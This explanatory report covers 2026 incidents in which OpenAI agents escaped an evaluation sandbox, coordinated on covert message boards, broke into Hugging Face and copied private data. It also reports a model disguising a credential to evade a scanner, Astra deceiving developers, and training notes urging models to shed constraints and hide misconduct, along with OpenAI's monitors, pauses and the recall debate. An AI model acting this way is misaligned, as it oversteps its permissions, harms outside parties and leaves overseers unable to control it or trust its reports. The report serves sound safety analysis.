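OpenAI had two early chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using the store as a message board during a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. The leaders who handled the next incident did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

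That incident came late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It brought a rebuilt store online early on 6 July. The rebuild erased the board as a side effect of the security team's work to repair a break-in. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents started a new board, this time writing their messages in the names of folders instead of in files.

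### Why erasing the messages was not enough

The rebuild repaired only the shared environment, and many agents could still write to the new store. The tendency to look for such a channel was in the model's weights. The agents behind the new board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of this model's training runs and found that serious unauthorized communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply during the run. Training had reinforced the habit, which OpenAI thinks grew out of legitimate exercises in which agents share work through an approved tool. An agent with an empty memory could therefore come up with a message board without having seen the old one.

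The tasks had not changed either. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the new board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way out of the sandbox and join the board.

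Most of the agents on the board had already worked out the right flag by a shortcut. They kept going because the ExploitGym paper describes a second check for whether the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents gained nothing by trying to get around it.

OpenAI could have removed much of this incentive by taking the unsolved tasks out of the test, which would have been far less work than correcting the model. But the habit would have remained in the weights and could have reappeared the next time an agent couldn't finish a task. OpenAI has since expanded its training to reward models that report a broken task or stop safely.

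### About 1,200 participants

The best figures on the second board come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to the public.

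OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a few percent joined the board. But a single agent started it, and within a few hours more than 50 others had found it and sent over a thousand messages. Like the contaminated folder in the epidemic model, the board could influence new agents after the agents that wrote its messages had stopped running.

Resetting individual agents didn't help for the same reason. The agents' containers were reset from time to time, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. Some agents tried to trigger a reset to erase evidence of cheating from their own records. METR found no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July.

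Some agents refused to take part. One read about the attack and concluded that it was "clearly unethical", and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent paused because it had no authorization, then went ahead when a second agent posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI doesn't give the number of refusals. METR counted 533 agents as active on the board around the start of the attack and found that more than 90% of them soon joined in. That count may exclude agents that looked at the board once and went back to work.

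An agent that refused in one conversation might have joined in another with the same weights, so OpenAI could not have used the refusals to identify a healthy part of the fleet to keep.

METR's counts are probably more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July, and the counts exclude the first board.

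### The same model in a different setup

OpenAI's products run with system prompts, software restrictions and automatic reviews that the evaluation left out. The omission was partly deliberate, to measure what the models could do without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the system prompt and software used in OpenAI's products.

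This changed the configuration but not the weights, which helps explain why OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.6 Sol while it investigated what other copies of the model had done. The repair of 5 and 6 July had instead cleaned up the environment and then let agents back in with the same weights, tasks and light instructions.

The 100-fold figure comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, and the company doesn't name the model it tested. A reduction of this size protects a fleet less than it protects a single user. If half of 10,000 agents would try to break out under the evaluation's settings, a 100-fold reduction would still leave 50 that tried, and any one of them could start a board for the others.

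OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs of misbehavior, but it had not applied them to these evaluations. Tests on the stored records suggest that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors it had at the time might not have done as well, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for.

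### From one evaluation to the training of new models

On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and the next day OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI then extended its corrections from the evaluation to the model, related models and the training of other models.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Stopped ExploitGym and blocked it from running again, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that they had created |
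| By 23 July | Shut down work with the research model's family and locked its weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family |
| After the incident | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer |

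OpenAI held every copy of these models, so quarantining them was far easier than withdrawing a model that others have downloaded. Even so, it took six days after the main lockdown to find the last checkpoint, which was getting little use.

Quarantining the research model would not have been enough by itself. On 19 July agents running on a different internal model, which had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, found material that the attackers had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. This model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major release, but the later stages of its training were different. This time OpenAI removed Artifactory from that research environment altogether.

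None of these steps reversed the effects outside OpenAI. The agents had copied four private code repositories and some other private data from Hugging Face, and moved part of that data through public pages. Hugging Face could revoke and replace stolen credentials, but nobody could undo the copying.

### Restarting the work piece by piece

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided separately for each workload whether it could resume. Safety and alignment work moved to the new, more isolated environments first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this process and reports that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the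 models being monitored. The company also reports great cost and delays to its research but gives no total.

The new procedure is meant to prevent a repeat of 27 June, when staff knew about the board and let the evaluation continue. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the burden of proof now falls on whoever wants to continue the run.

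This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Besides the message boards, OpenAI had a second reason to pause: on 7 August it concluded that Astra might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help, which counts as a critical risk under its policy. The length of the pause therefore doesn't show how long it would have taken to repair the July faults alone.

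OpenAI's accounts describe additional training and tighter controls for Astra, which amounts to rolling forward. OpenAI did not say that it had returned Astra to a version from before the first board. In August, chief executive Sam Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The newsletter thezvi argued from this that either the problem went beyond the models exposed to the board or OpenAI had not reverted the others.

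OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) offers evidence that the additional training worked. The company added decoy targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in products, tried to access the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, if Astra was tested 100 times, for example, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%. The test also closely resembles the incident that prompted it, so it is a better check for the original fault than for related ones.

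Other evidence suggests that the improvement was narrower. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the largest gains were in areas close to the Hugging Face incident and that more realistic tests still showed comparable misbehavior. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that in a simulated cybersecurity task set by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project that was outside its task and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. It sometimes did this even though its instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet.

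OpenAI released Astra in stages from 3 September, starting with a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It then withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, attributes the decision to internal tests that raised concerns about safety and alignment. Unlike the summer pause, this one kept an already trained model from customers.

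The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* doubts that pauses in training will matter much if OpenAI can produce a stronger successor largely within a week. A pause gives OpenAI time to secure the research environment, as it did in August, but less time to study a model's behavior if a new model soon replaces it.

### The long-running model that returned to limited use

OpenAI had already paused and restored another internal model, the one that posted a training method publicly against its instructions. This model can work on a problem for a very long time, and by May a small number of staff were using it. In one case it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automatic scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential so the scanner wouldn't recognize it, and told the user it was doing so.

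OpenAI paused access. It had noticed that models became worse at retaining their instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable on its own. If the monitor detects the model getting around a restriction, it can pause the session for the user to review. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

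To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with them in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. That judgment is hard to check from outside. In one case, the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop in its computing environment. The command timed out without running, and OpenAI doesn't say what it would have interrupted.

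A replay can also make a correction look better than it is. The recreated situations were imperfect, and the model doesn't always make the same choice twice, so a run without misbehavior may be partly due to chance. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The long-running model had a small group of users who could watch its work and stop it, and a monitor that covered each whole session. OpenAI had developed a workable repair for this model but had not yet extended it to the ExploitGym agents, which ran by the thousand without those monitors and with nobody following each one.

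### Notes to a future self

Agents can also leave instructions for themselves. Forlini (2026) reported in September that a version of Astra still in training had written notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints in later work (*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). One note included the instruction to "feel no obligation to be subservient". OpenAI found 27 such cases in one training run.

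OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams described this as relatively infrequent but worth investigating. The count of 27 cases is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the run included. If it included 100,000, the rate would be about one in 3,700, and a tester would need to read roughly 11,000 records for a 95% chance of finding one. A rare note can still matter if the model reads it back and follows it for the rest of a long task.

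During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also found "many" notes that advised the model to hide mistakes or misconduct from the people overseeing it. One told it to be transparent only if asked. These notes make correction harder, because an operator that relies on the agent's account of its work may not learn that anything needs correcting.

Forlini reports no remedy for either kind of note. Deleting the notes would not be enough if training had rewarded the work in which they appeared. The operator would also have to stop rewarding such work or go back to a checkpoint from before the habit developed.

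OpenAI disclosed these cases under a new voluntary reporting framework, which it had promised after outside researchers discovered that its agents had used a German wiki as another message board. The discovery showed that the agents could leave messages on sites that OpenAI could not wipe or rebuild. It doesn't prove that the July corrections failed, since the agents may have used the wiki before those corrections.

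### Whether to withdraw agents from the market

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wants a broader response than pauses inside companies. On 10 October, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) called for the US government to impose a temporary recall. He compares the agents to a car with defective brakes, which should stay off the market until it is fixed. A New York Times report of an incident at Anthropic convinced him that the fault lies in the current generation of agents, not just in OpenAI. He also quotes David Robinson, who had recently left the industry and warned that its safety precautions are weaker than outsiders might imagine.

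In August, Anthropic had maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The incident Marcus cites makes that claim harder to accept.

OpenAI argues that agents should stay in use because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything they will do. It therefore proposes giving a model to a few users, watching it closely, pausing it when something goes wrong, and turning each failure into a new test before letting more people use it. The long-running model's faults support this argument, because they appeared only when people used it for real work. A company that kept such a model out of use until it seemed safe might never have found them.

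The weakness of this approach is that it depends on people acting on what they see. OpenAI's staff saw the first message board in May and again in June, but the evaluation went on until July. The 30-minute rule is a direct response to that failure, but the company has published little evidence of how staff apply it when a pause would be expensive.

Marcus's proposed ban on selling agents would not have stopped the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because they were in an internal evaluation. OpenAI's experiments also suggest that a model is much less likely to behave this way in the company's products than in the evaluation. Marcus doesn't specify what test an agent would have to pass before it could return, and the disagreement over Astra shows how hard that would be to settle.

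The comparison with cars also allows for partial restrictions, such as California's freeway ban for Waymo. A similar restriction on agents would remove their internet access, or limit it to approved sites, while letting them work on files that their users provide. This would address the combination that worries Marcus, but agents could no longer do much of what people use them for, such as research and bookings.

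Any such restriction would be easier to enforce on agents that run on a company's own servers. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones that anyone can download, to be about as capable soon. A recall can't retrieve downloaded copies, and it could take commercial agents away from defenders while attackers kept using open ones. But the same prediction gives Marcus a reason to want an early decision, since the longer governments wait, the smaller the share of capable agents a recall will reach.
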